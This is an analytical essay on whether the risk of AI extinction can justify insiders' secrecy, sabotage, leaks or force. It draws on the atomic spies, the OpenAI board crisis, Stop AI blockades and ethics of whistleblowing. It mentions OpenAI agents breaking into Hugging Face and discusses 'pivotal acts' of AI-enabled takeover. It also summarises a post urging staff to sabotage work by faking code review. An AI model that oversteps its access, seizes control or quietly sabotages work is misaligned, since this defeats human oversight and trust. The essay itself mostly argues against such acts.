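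Conversely, people can agree to keep a secret. In June 1940, after German troops had overrun much of France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on splitting uranium to a committee of scientists before publishing them. The committee withheld the sensitive ones, without any government involvement. That year Fermi had also reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it would not and turned to a much scarcer material. In both 1939 and 1940, publishing meant acting alone against a group that had chosen secrecy.

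The unilateralist's curse is therefore not a general argument against secrecy or breaking the law. Thousands of people may agree to break a law together, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to laws only where general obedience would prevent the problem. They note that national laws may not prevent it when a decision affects the whole world, because the country that most favours a risky project is also the most likely to permit it. But someone who plans to act secretly and alone often has to give up the simplest protection against error, which is asking colleagues what they think, because asking could reveal the plan.

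## What are the consequences of secrecy, lawbreaking and force?

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, secretly gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb. They could not ask their colleagues for advice, and neither knew that the other was doing the same.

### What the atomic spies changed

Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, began helping Soviet intelligence in 1941, soon after joining the British bomb project. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In his 1950 confession he said he had trusted Soviet policy completely and believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia destroy each other. Hall, an American prodigy, approached the Soviets in October 1944, at about 19. In the 1990s he said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, especially if a depression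 followed the war.

The Franck committee used official channels and changed nothing, but the two spies influenced events. Their separate reports agreed, which made the information easier to trust. Soviet engineers closely copied the American plutonium bomb for their first test, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that without the spies the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. The spies may have saved less time than that, because the Soviets' biggest problem was a shortage of uranium.

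It is much harder to say whether an earlier Soviet bomb made the world safer. Hall's defenders think it discouraged the United States from using nuclear weapons in the Korean War. But Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South only months after the Soviet test, and the bomb may have made him bolder. Both arguments depend on what American and Soviet leaders would have done if the bomb had come later, and we can't tell that from the records.

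The security measures are easier to trace. Britain and the United States were negotiating to renew their nuclear cooperation when British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950. The talks collapsed, and the two countries did not fully resume cooperation until 1958. Britain also began investigating the private lives and politics of officials in sensitive posts. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to his courier and then to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. A week after Fuchs's arrest, Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign against supposed communists in government. Fuchs's spying made suspicion of scientists look reasonable, though McCarthy would have found other material without it. Much of the harm fell on people who had leaked nothing, while Hall, who had passed secrets, never faced trial because the evidence came from decoded Soviet cables that the government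 wanted to keep secret.

### Why the OpenAI board's decision lasted five days

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board acted lawfully, since it controlled the company and could remove him. But the directors prepared in secret and told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the announcement.

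More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman was returning, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

One of those directors, Helen Toner, gave a fuller explanation the following May. She said Altman had repeatedly withheld or misrepresented information, that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that two executives had given the board evidence about his conduct. The directors had kept their plan secret because they expected him to undermine it. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety. It found that the directors had acted within their authority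 but had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

The board did a lot of damage by not explaining its decision. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation with no examples, and many outsiders guessed that the board had found an alarming breakthrough or acted on effective altruist ideology. Publishing Toner's examples on the first day would probably have won over some staff and journalists.

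But they might not have prevented the decision from being reversed. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone stay under his successor. Because the directors acted in secret, Altman could not organise against them beforehand, but they also did not find out how little support they had.

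### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI that can match or exceed people. Its founders came from PauseAI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, threw them out because they wanted to break the law.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained shut the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the pavement a few feet away. When they refused to move, officers cut the chain and cited them, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). In June 2026, a jury convicted one of the protesters, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly.

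Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one count, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, or seven after credits, and ordered her to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's offices. Several Stop AI members had been arrested since 2024, but she was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* reports that she began her sentence on 14 August.

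The protesters had wanted a trial. Stop AI said it would be the first time ordinary jurors were asked about the threat of extinction, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for the defence. But NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes a supporter as saying that the jury rejected the protester's necessity defence, the claim that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The jurors could have rejected it even if they thought AI was dangerous, because in California the defence also requires an emergency and no adequate legal alternative, and the police had offered to let her protest on the pavement.

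There is no sign that the blockade changed OpenAI's plans. Kaufmyn said the group was turning to City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". Other protesters still targeted the company. In August 2026, police arrested about 13 students after a two-hour occupation of its Washington office, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

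Other campaigners protested legally, by going on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had left the group, sat outside Anthropic's headquarters from 1 September 2025 and lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's London office and kept it up for about a week. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi says that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company but that coming back every day does. Morgan (2026) writes that the strikes drew press coverage but that neither company responded. Like the blockaders, the strikers gained nothing from the companies, but they avoided a court case.

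### When does disruption help a cause?

The AI protests have been too small and recent to show how disruption affects public support, so the best evidence comes from other movements. A movement's more confrontational wing, which researchers call its radical flank, can make moderates look reasonable by comparison or damage the whole movement's reputation.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the first possibility in 2022, in two online experiments with 2,772 people who read about fictional animal-rights or climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property. A group with extreme demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

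A study of real protests found something similar. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and the rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The change was small, and the survey had no control group, so other events may have contributed, such as the United Nations climate summit that was in the news that week.

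Radical tactics usually reduce support for the groups that use them. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property, mainly because they identified with the protesters less. In five of the six, support for the cause also fell. These results are compatible with the radical-flank effect. A movement with a well-known moderate wing may gain from disruption because people can support the moderates instead, while a movement without one may only lose support.

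Violence does more damage. Riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016 during a survey there, so Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza could compare people who answered before and after. Support for the 15-M protest movement was about 12 percentage points lower after the riots, although it hardly changed among core supporters. Omar Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near non-violent protests. To estimate the effect of violence, he compared places with different rainfall in April 1968, because rain kept people indoors after the murder of Martin Luther King. The violent protests probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans.

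A protest can achieve more than public support. Transformer describes Insulate Britain's unpopular roadblocks. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, credits them with drawing much more attention to home insulation, and says moderate groups then secured policy changes. It is uncertain how much the roadblocks contributed to those changes, but insulation was a cheap, familiar measure that ministers could adopt without endorsing the protesters.

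A ban on superintelligence would be expensive and unfamiliar. Another difference, according to a commenter on *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action*, an Effective Altruism Forum post in favour of civil disobedience, is that an early blockade over AI could define the cause. One more climate blockade is unlikely to do that, because people have protested about the climate for decades. The commenter feared that an early AI blockade might make engineers hostile to safety work, and wanted activists to consult others first because of the unilateralist's curse. The commenter's argument was stronger before Jacob Coxon's warning spread widely in 2026.

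### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Prosecutors say he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". The document also called for killing AI executives and investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

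The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

The motives behind other incidents that month are less clear. Two days after the attack, someone in a car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, a charge that does not imply a political motive. Days before the attack, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Opposition to data centres is usually about electricity and noise, so this shooting is not good evidence of violence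 motivated by fear of extinction either.

Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disclosed that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one of them. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would.

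In November 2025 one of Stop AI's co-founders hit the group's leader during an argument and, according to the leader, said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled him, and he disappeared. One of its members then warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company staff, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat.

Critics blamed the campaigners' language. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, argues that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. PauseAI replies that without peaceful groups to join, frightened people would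 act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Both claims are plausible, and a single case involving a defendant with a serious mental illness can't show which effect is larger. Company heads, including Altman, have also warned of extinction, so the public would still hear such warnings if campaigners toned down their language.

The attack took up campaigners' time and hurt their reputation. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with Congress, and was asked on landing about a man she had never worked with. But the following month, Illinois legislators still passed the audit requirement campaigners wanted, with no votes against it in the House. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that radical outbursts can even make a movement's moderates more credible. Nobody seems to have measured whether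 this one did, and the Barcelona result is a reason for caution. The effect would probably have been much worse if the attack had killed someone rather than burnt a gate.

### Why violence would not prevent extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects extinction, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence would not work, however desperate the situation. He is responding to some people's suspicion that anyone who truly expected extinction would approve of violence. If the head of a laboratory quit, the owners would appoint someone else, and if a company failed, its rivals would buy its chips. No single researcher knows the secret of superintelligence, and a machine built in another country would be just as deadly. He therefore argues that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity.

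Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that puts the most powerful chips under supervision, backed by military force if necessary. In 2023 he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and opponents have quoted this as a call for terrorism. He replies that a state can announce its rules in advance, so people can avoid the force by obeying them. People can't avoid attacks by individuals this way, and such attacks frighten the public and politicians who would have to support a treaty.

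Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that non-violent movements succeed more often. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 per cent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. But those campaigns sought to overthrow governments or win independence, and groups may turn to violence when their prospects are already poor. The point about replacement is stronger because it depends only on how the industry works.

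*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on LessWrong, predicts further harms from violence. Companies could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits and exclude sceptics. Politicians might refuse meetings, and China might end talks with anyone connected to the movement. Frightened executives might rush. The post gives little evidence for these predictions, but British and American nuclear talks collapsed after Fuchs's arrest, which shows that one person's act can end cooperation between governments. Five months after the attack on Altman's home, however, Anthropic promised outside evaluators more access, so a single attack did not make the companies shut everyone out.

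Journalists and officials linked PauseAI to the April attack within days, although the suspect had never held a role there. A commenter doubts that the stigma would spread, because violent environmentalists have done little harm to mainstream climate groups. But those groups are famous and long established, and a young movement that few people can tell apart from its fringe is more vulnerable.

### The "pivotal act"

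The most extreme proposal is for an AI company to carry out a "pivotal act". In a pivotal act, the first group to build a safe and very powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

The case for using force has three steps. Human-level AI could cause extinction unless its makers are extremely careful. If the first group to build it is careful but lets others continue, one of them will eventually make a fatal mistake. The first group should therefore use its AI to shut down the others' projects, by force if necessary, because nobody else will do so in time.

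The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts the first two steps but rejects the third in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious, though the leading companies did not seem to accept it. He thinks that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff who expect to fight the whole world will struggle to cooperate with other institutions, and as the team grows they will begin to suspect each other. People who leave will talk about the plan, and rivals will then fear for their property and safety and race to avoid being shut down. If the group reaches its goal first, it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it, perhaps using an AI that only seems safe.

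Critch also thinks the argument overlooks how people outside the company might respond. A company would probably develop AI with alarming abilities before it had human-level AI, and could show those abilities to influential outsiders, who might support regulation. He agrees that humanity should be able to shut down an AI that has escaped control, but he does not want AI companies to hold that power.

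His critics grant that a company with such intentions would make enemies, but they reply that listing a plan's drawbacks does not show that another plan is better. They ask whether persuading the world's governments to act together is more likely to work, and some think it is far less likely. One of them wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can make humanity do it. The critics also point out that governments have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although that danger is easier to understand and less money is at stake.

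This is a fair criticism of Critch's essay, but critics who call the act easier than diplomacy also leave out part of its difficulty. Destroying rivals' equipment once would not be enough, because governments would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild. To stop them, the company would have to resist every major state or take control of them, and it would need an AI capable and trustworthy enough to do that safely. Building such an AI may be as hard as the problem the plan was meant to avoid.

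Events since 2022 partly support each side. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed shutdown powers and the heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, much as Critch had hoped outsiders would respond to evidence. But so far the response has mostly been proposals and promises. Congress has not passed the Frontier Act, which would give the government the power to stop a company.

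## Can the risk of extinction justify illegitimate action by insiders?

Most of the spies, secret plotters and blockaders who tried to reduce great dangers either failed or caused harm they didn't intend. That record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether an insider who expects extinction could ever be right to deceive an employer, break a promise or damage a project.

### Why the answer might be yes

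An engineer at a frontier developer might become convinced that the next model could kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, an act that cut the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average, without counting anyone not yet born. Most people would break a confidentiality agreement to save one life, so it is hard to see why the engineer should not break one to save 800,000.

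The people in danger never agreed to the risk, and an engineer's promise to keep the company's secrets has limits. Delmas (2015) points out in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that a gangster who has promised his boss to kill a rival has no duty to do it. She draws on the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, who argues that when a role's formal rules conflict with the moral responsibilities behind it, people should usually follow the responsibilities. A safety researcher's job is to keep people safe, so on this view the researcher may have to defy a manager who wants silence.

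Lawful routes can also be too slow. President Truman never saw Szilard's petition, and Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by December 2026. In *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018), Walzer compares exposing a monstrous government operation to stopping a massacre, which anyone who can should do, whatever the consequences for the killers.

Some rule-breakers look right in hindsight. Rosa Parks broke a bus segregation law, and few people now think she should have obeyed it.

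These arguments support disclosure better than secret sabotage. If the wrong is gambling with people's lives without asking them, the natural remedy is to tell them about it. An insider who secretly sabotages the project also decides for them without asking.

### People who are sure they are right

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggested that evolution has shaped people to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. The belief feels to them like a plain fact. Yudkowsky called this running on "corrupted hardware" and argued that people who know they have this flaw should follow rules such as "do not cheat to seize power", even when cheating seems likely to help everyone.

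The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the advice doesn't depend on it, because many sincere people have done terrible things. The advice applies best to acts that would give the insider power, such as taking control of a company's most capable model. It applies less well to someone who risks prison to publish a document, since a selfish bias would push that person towards keeping quiet. Resentment of a boss or a wish to be important could still distort the decision.

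Philosophers often test such rules with a case in which you know for certain that you can save five people only by pushing one person in front of a train. Yudkowsky replies that no human can be that certain, but admits that this seems to him like a dodge, because life can force such choices on people. He accepts that a mind with reliable judgement might be right to sacrifice the one person. His rule therefore protects against error, and it would give an insider no reason to hold back if error were impossible.

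A technician who unplugs a machine that they see is about to release a deadly virus is close to that situation, because anyone else in the room could confirm the danger. Nobody can yet confirm a forecast of extinction from AI in that way, and well-informed people disagree enormously about it.

### What deception costs later

Paul Christiano, who later led safety work at OpenAI, proposed a different test in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He recommends judging an action by its consequences, while imagining that choosing it makes everyone know you are the kind of person who would choose it. A safety researcher thinking of secretly corrupting a training run would have to consider what the company would have done if it had known in advance that the researcher was willing to do this. It would probably never have hired the researcher, and it might not have hired other people with similar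 fears either.

Real employers can't see the future, but they judge people by their reputation, their manner and the behaviour of others like them. Christiano argues that together these influences have nearly the same effect as an imaginary employer who can see the future. Secrecy helps less than you would expect, because people react more strongly to betrayals that were hard to catch. If the chance of detection falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent but the reaction becomes ten times as severe, the expected penalty stays the same.

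*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) goes further, arguing that people trust someone who hates lying more than someone who avoids lies only to protect a reputation. This is awkward for anyone who says openly that the future of humanity is at stake, because an employer may wonder whether they would keep a promise that seemed to make it harder to protect that future.

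Appeals to lost trust can be lazy, however. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, often say a doctor shouldn't kill one patient to give her organs to two others because it would destroy trust in medicine. Critics who ignore such indirect effects are said to be attacking "naive consequentialism". The title of *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* (2025) expresses a fair worry about that phrase, since people can use it to end an argument without estimating how much trust an act would destroy.

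Christiano's reply is weakest in two situations. One is an act that nobody could ever discover or predict, which he regards as so rare that it should hardly affect how people behave. The other, more troubling situation is when an insider is certain that everyone will die next week. Trust is valuable because people will need to cooperate later, and this insider would have no future cooperation to protect. But an insider who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent still thinks the world has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and if it does, the damage to trust would last.

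About six years after writing the post, Christiano commented that he still broadly endorsed it but no longer thought consequences were the only way to justify such principles. He suspected that "motivated cognition" had played some part in his attempts to derive every moral norm from its consequences. If betraying someone's trust is partly wrong in itself, an insider needs a stronger case for doing it than if only the consequences mattered.

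### Everyone else who would use the same excuse

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its safety teams, imagines in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he had been a physicist in the 1940s. There were plausible arguments both for joining the Manhattan Project and for bombing Japan, in each case that a lesser horror would prevent a greater one. He concludes that people facing such choices should ask which rules would be good for everyone in a similar position to follow, including those who are mistaken.

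A rule allowing insiders to deceive or sabotage whenever they sincerely believe humanity's survival is at stake would permit action by people whose beliefs cannot all be right. A researcher who fears superintelligence could use it to justify damaging a model. A colleague who thinks the real danger is a Chinese victory could use it to justify falsifying a safety test that was delaying the release. Theodore Hall, who feared an American monopoly, could have used it to defend giving bomb secrets to Stalin's government.

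A more careful rule would cover fewer of these people. It might require an immediate danger, confirmed by independent experts, that no lawful action could stop in time. If the facts were that extreme and certain, an exception would do little harm. The law already has something similar in the necessity defence, which the Stop AI protester Wynd Kaufmyn tried without success. So this reply rules out a broad permission to break the rules, but not every narrow one.

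The remaining difficulty is that a secret saboteur decides alone whether the sabotage meets the rule, whereas Kaufmyn had to convince twelve jurors in open court.

### Who gave the insider the authority?

Saunders began to form these principles during a discussion of OpenAI's plan for handling dangerous models. The first draft left open whether the company would release a model it had rated a "critical" risk, a category that included models capable of causing millions of deaths. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company made that promise.

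The executive was suggesting that OpenAI could impose a risk on the whole world if it thought this was right. Saunders's principles are mostly a response to that idea. Saunders argues that people making a dangerous decision should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, and should at least involve people with no money or power at stake. They should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Saunders suggests that benefits slightly greater than the harms are not enough, that benefits ten times the harms might be, and that independent reviewers should check the case. Saunders also argues that nobody should give power to people who cannot be held to account.

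An insider who secretly sabotages a company fails the same tests, because the saboteur also takes a risk on everyone's behalf without consulting or answering to anyone. Saunders mentions wartime attacks on heavy-water production in Norway and the computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and thinks sabotage might sometimes be better than a reckless race. But Saunders would not condone sabotage today, and would never condone it by anyone except a government. For an employee who is denied information or sees bad decisions go uncorrected, "the safest default option is to just leave".

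This reply assumes that some legitimate authority exists and can act in time. If the government had ordered the dangerous project and silenced its critics, an insider might have nobody to turn to. Delmas thinks citizens of a tyranny have little or no duty to respect its secrets. Saunders also says that when a failure would be permanent, people should fear acting more than doing nothing. This advice makes sense when doing nothing is fairly safe, but if catastrophe were certain unless someone intervened, doing nothing would cause the permanent failure.

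### A calculation that depends on a guess

Real insiders don't have certainty, so they have to compare probabilities. Suppose an insider considers secretly disabling part of a project. The sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of working, which would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. There is also a 60 per cent chance that the company finds out, excludes cautious staff and stops sharing information with outsiders. That response would add half a percentage point to the risk, whether or not the sabotage worked.

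On average, the act removes 0.2 percentage points of risk (20 per cent of one point) and adds 0.3 (60 per cent of half a point), so it makes extinction more likely by 0.1 points. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million extra expected deaths. The table shows the results for different chances of exposure, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance of exposure | Average risk removed, points | Average risk added, points | Net change in risk, points |
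|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 |

If the chance of exposure is 30 per cent, the same act saves four million lives on average. Above 40 per cent, it would cause more deaths than it prevents, and the insider has no good way to find out whether the true chance is that high. Few people have tried anything similar, and those who succeeded may never have told anyone. Asking a colleague would help, but it would also make exposure more likely.

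Higher stakes don't strengthen the insider's case, because they multiply the harm of a wrong guess as much as the benefit of a right one. The action would meet Saunders's standard, that benefits be ten times the harms, only if the chance of exposure were 4 per cent or less. The risk is greater if several employees could do the same thing, because the one who most underestimates the danger of exposure is the most likely to go ahead (the unilateralist's curse).

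Acting openly avoids much of this problem. Someone who resigns and publishes a warning doesn't have to estimate the chance of being found out, though the warning could still backfire in other ways.

### Does civil disobedience cover it?

Philosophers have long argued about when people in a democracy may break the rules for a good cause. The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience comes from John Rawls, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. He defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, meant to change a law or policy. In his account, people who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole.

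Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified only under three conditions. It should oppose a serious, long-standing injustice that most people can recognise from principles they already accept. It should be a last resort. And groups with equally good grievances should coordinate so that their combined protests don't overwhelm society.

Rawls's first condition fits existential risk badly, because a forecast of extinction is not a long-standing injustice. Ronald Dworkin similarly rejected anti-nuclear lawbreaking because he thought it rested on a judgement about policy instead of a basic principle of justice. Robert Goodin replied that the line between the two is arbitrary. Goodin has the better argument, since a government that knowingly let a company endanger all its citizens would be failing in its most basic duty to them. But Rawls's condition still matters in practice, because people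 can't see for themselves whether a model is likely to kill them in the way that television viewers could see that segregation was unjust.

It is also hard to show that illegitimate action is a last resort. Rawls did not expect people to repeat failed petitions forever, and thought it was enough if the majority had shown itself immovable or apathetic. American campaigners could have said that about Congress in 2023, but by late 2026 the claim was much harder to make because legislators in both parties were drafting bills.

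Philosophers disagree more about secrecy. Rawls wanted people to act openly and even to warn the authorities beforehand. Critics object that a warning lets the police prevent the protest. Brownlee thinks people may prepare in secret if they take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents on American surveillance. Delmas calls covert acts "uncivil" but doesn't assume they are wrong. Jennifer Welchman goes furthest and would allow covert sabotage and even blackmail to obstruct an injustice.

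An insider could therefore find a philosopher to support almost any method. But the more persuasive examples of forceful disobedience, such as attacking a slave owner who is chasing a runaway, involve a visible victim. The rescuer also learns at once whether the runaway escaped, while someone who corrupts a training run may never know whether doing so saved anyone.

### Tests for a justified leak

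Leaking differs from sabotage because it gives other people information and leaves the next decision to them. Delmas still thinks leaking a democracy's secrets needs a special defence. She calls it "political vigilantism", which means crossing the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. Citizens of a democracy set those boundaries together, through their representatives, so one person should not normally override them.

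Delmas would usually accept a leak that meets three conditions. The leak must expose serious wrongdoing by the government, or a secret policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. The leaker must also take serious precautions against harm, such as removing names and choosing responsible recipients.

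Walzer's conditions are similar but stricter about openness. He says whistleblowers should first try to convince a superior, then reveal who they are, and give secrets only to people they can reasonably trust. Walzer thinks they take a moral risk, because only their fellow citizens can judge, afterwards, whether they were right. He thinks courts should usually punish them, though more lightly if they exposed something terrible, because the fear of punishment makes people think hard before they act. The political scientist Peter Feaver found Walzer too ready to defend whistleblowers, according to Walzer's summary quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Secret Sharers* (2018).

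*A justification of whistleblowing* (2018) argues that a disclosure should be informative, truthful and backed by evidence, and that good intentions are not enough. A leaked memo showing that a company had hidden a failed safety test could meet this standard, but an employee's leaked guess at the chance of extinction would give the public little information.

Boot argues in *Obligatory Whistleblowing* that leaking can even become a duty, because officials may have an obligation to help put right government wrongdoing, but that they may leak only if doing so meets conditions much like Delmas's.

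These tests concern governments. Companies have a weaker claim to secrecy because no voters gave them the right to decide what the public may know. But harm from a company leak may be harder to prevent. A document that proves a model is dangerous might also show criminals how to use it, and no newspaper could make a stolen copy of the model safe to publish.

### How Ellsberg's leak measures up

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst at RAND, helped write the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam that showed successive governments had misled the public about the war. He began copying the history in 1969 and offered it to several senators, including William Fulbright, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee. When none of them would make it public, he gave it to the *New York Times*, which started publishing it in June 1971.

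Ellsberg therefore meets Delmas's first two conditions. He also held back four volumes on peace negotiations to avoid disrupting the talks. Officials said the leak endangered troops and the nation, but Delmas reports that no evidence ever confirmed this. After about two weeks in hiding, Ellsberg surrendered and took responsibility. He faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

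Rawls might have objected to the secret copying, but Ellsberg satisfies Brownlee's more flexible test because he answered for it afterwards. The choice of recipient matters too. In 2010 Chelsea Manning gave a huge collection of diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, and Walzer faults her for not choosing a newspaper with a long record of public service. Delmas is more sympathetic to Manning, who had reported possible torture to a superior and been told to drop it, but thinks someone should have edited the cables more carefully.

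Walzer thinks most Americans have probably come to believe Ellsberg was right. The political science blog Duck of Minerva agrees that he "did things pretty much right", but asks whether he would have been a hero if he had released the papers two years earlier, when fewer people doubted the war. If not, his reputation depends partly on timing he couldn't fully control. An insider today can't know how the public will judge a leak, and if a leaker's mistake led to extinction, nobody would be left to judge it.

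Ellsberg is also a poor precedent for secret action against a feared catastrophe. He published records of past decisions, which journalists could read and officials could dispute. He left it to Congress and the voters to decide what to do about the war, rather than secretly damaging the war effort himself.

Daniel Ellsberg once planned a leak about existential risk. In his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled that he had also copied papers on American plans for nuclear war, which he meant to release after the Pentagon Papers. His brother buried them for safekeeping, and a storm destroyed the hiding place.

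### Should OpenAI's staff have worked badly on purpose?

The question became practical in early March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The LessWrong post *OpenAI employees* accused OpenAI's leaders of lying when they claimed to have obtained the same limits. Many people were saying that OpenAI's staff had a duty to resign, but the post said staff were only obliged "to stop doing good work".

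The suggestions included overlooking bugs, pretending to review code written by AI, ignoring a water leak, spending more time on office politics and blaming any problems on someone who had recently left. The writer argued that employees could slow OpenAI down, whereas customers who cancelled their subscriptions would hardly hurt it because most of its money came from investors. The writer added that employees had little to fear from being fired, since other companies would hire them.

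The writer's first justification was that OpenAI was helping to build dangerous weapons and that the race for more powerful AI would probably end badly for everyone. When readers objected to the dishonesty, the writer added that the company had broken its promises first. It had started as a charity that promised openness, then turned to profit, and now worked for the military. The writer argued that staff who had joined under the old promises therefore owed it nothing.

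Most critics replied that an employee who thinks the company is doing wrong can resign. One said every contract contains an unwritten clause that neither side is secretly trying to harm the other. A defender of the post answered that employees exchange work for pay and don't promise to share the chief executive's aims. OpenAI's official mission is to benefit all of humanity, so someone loyal to the mission might reasonably resist management.

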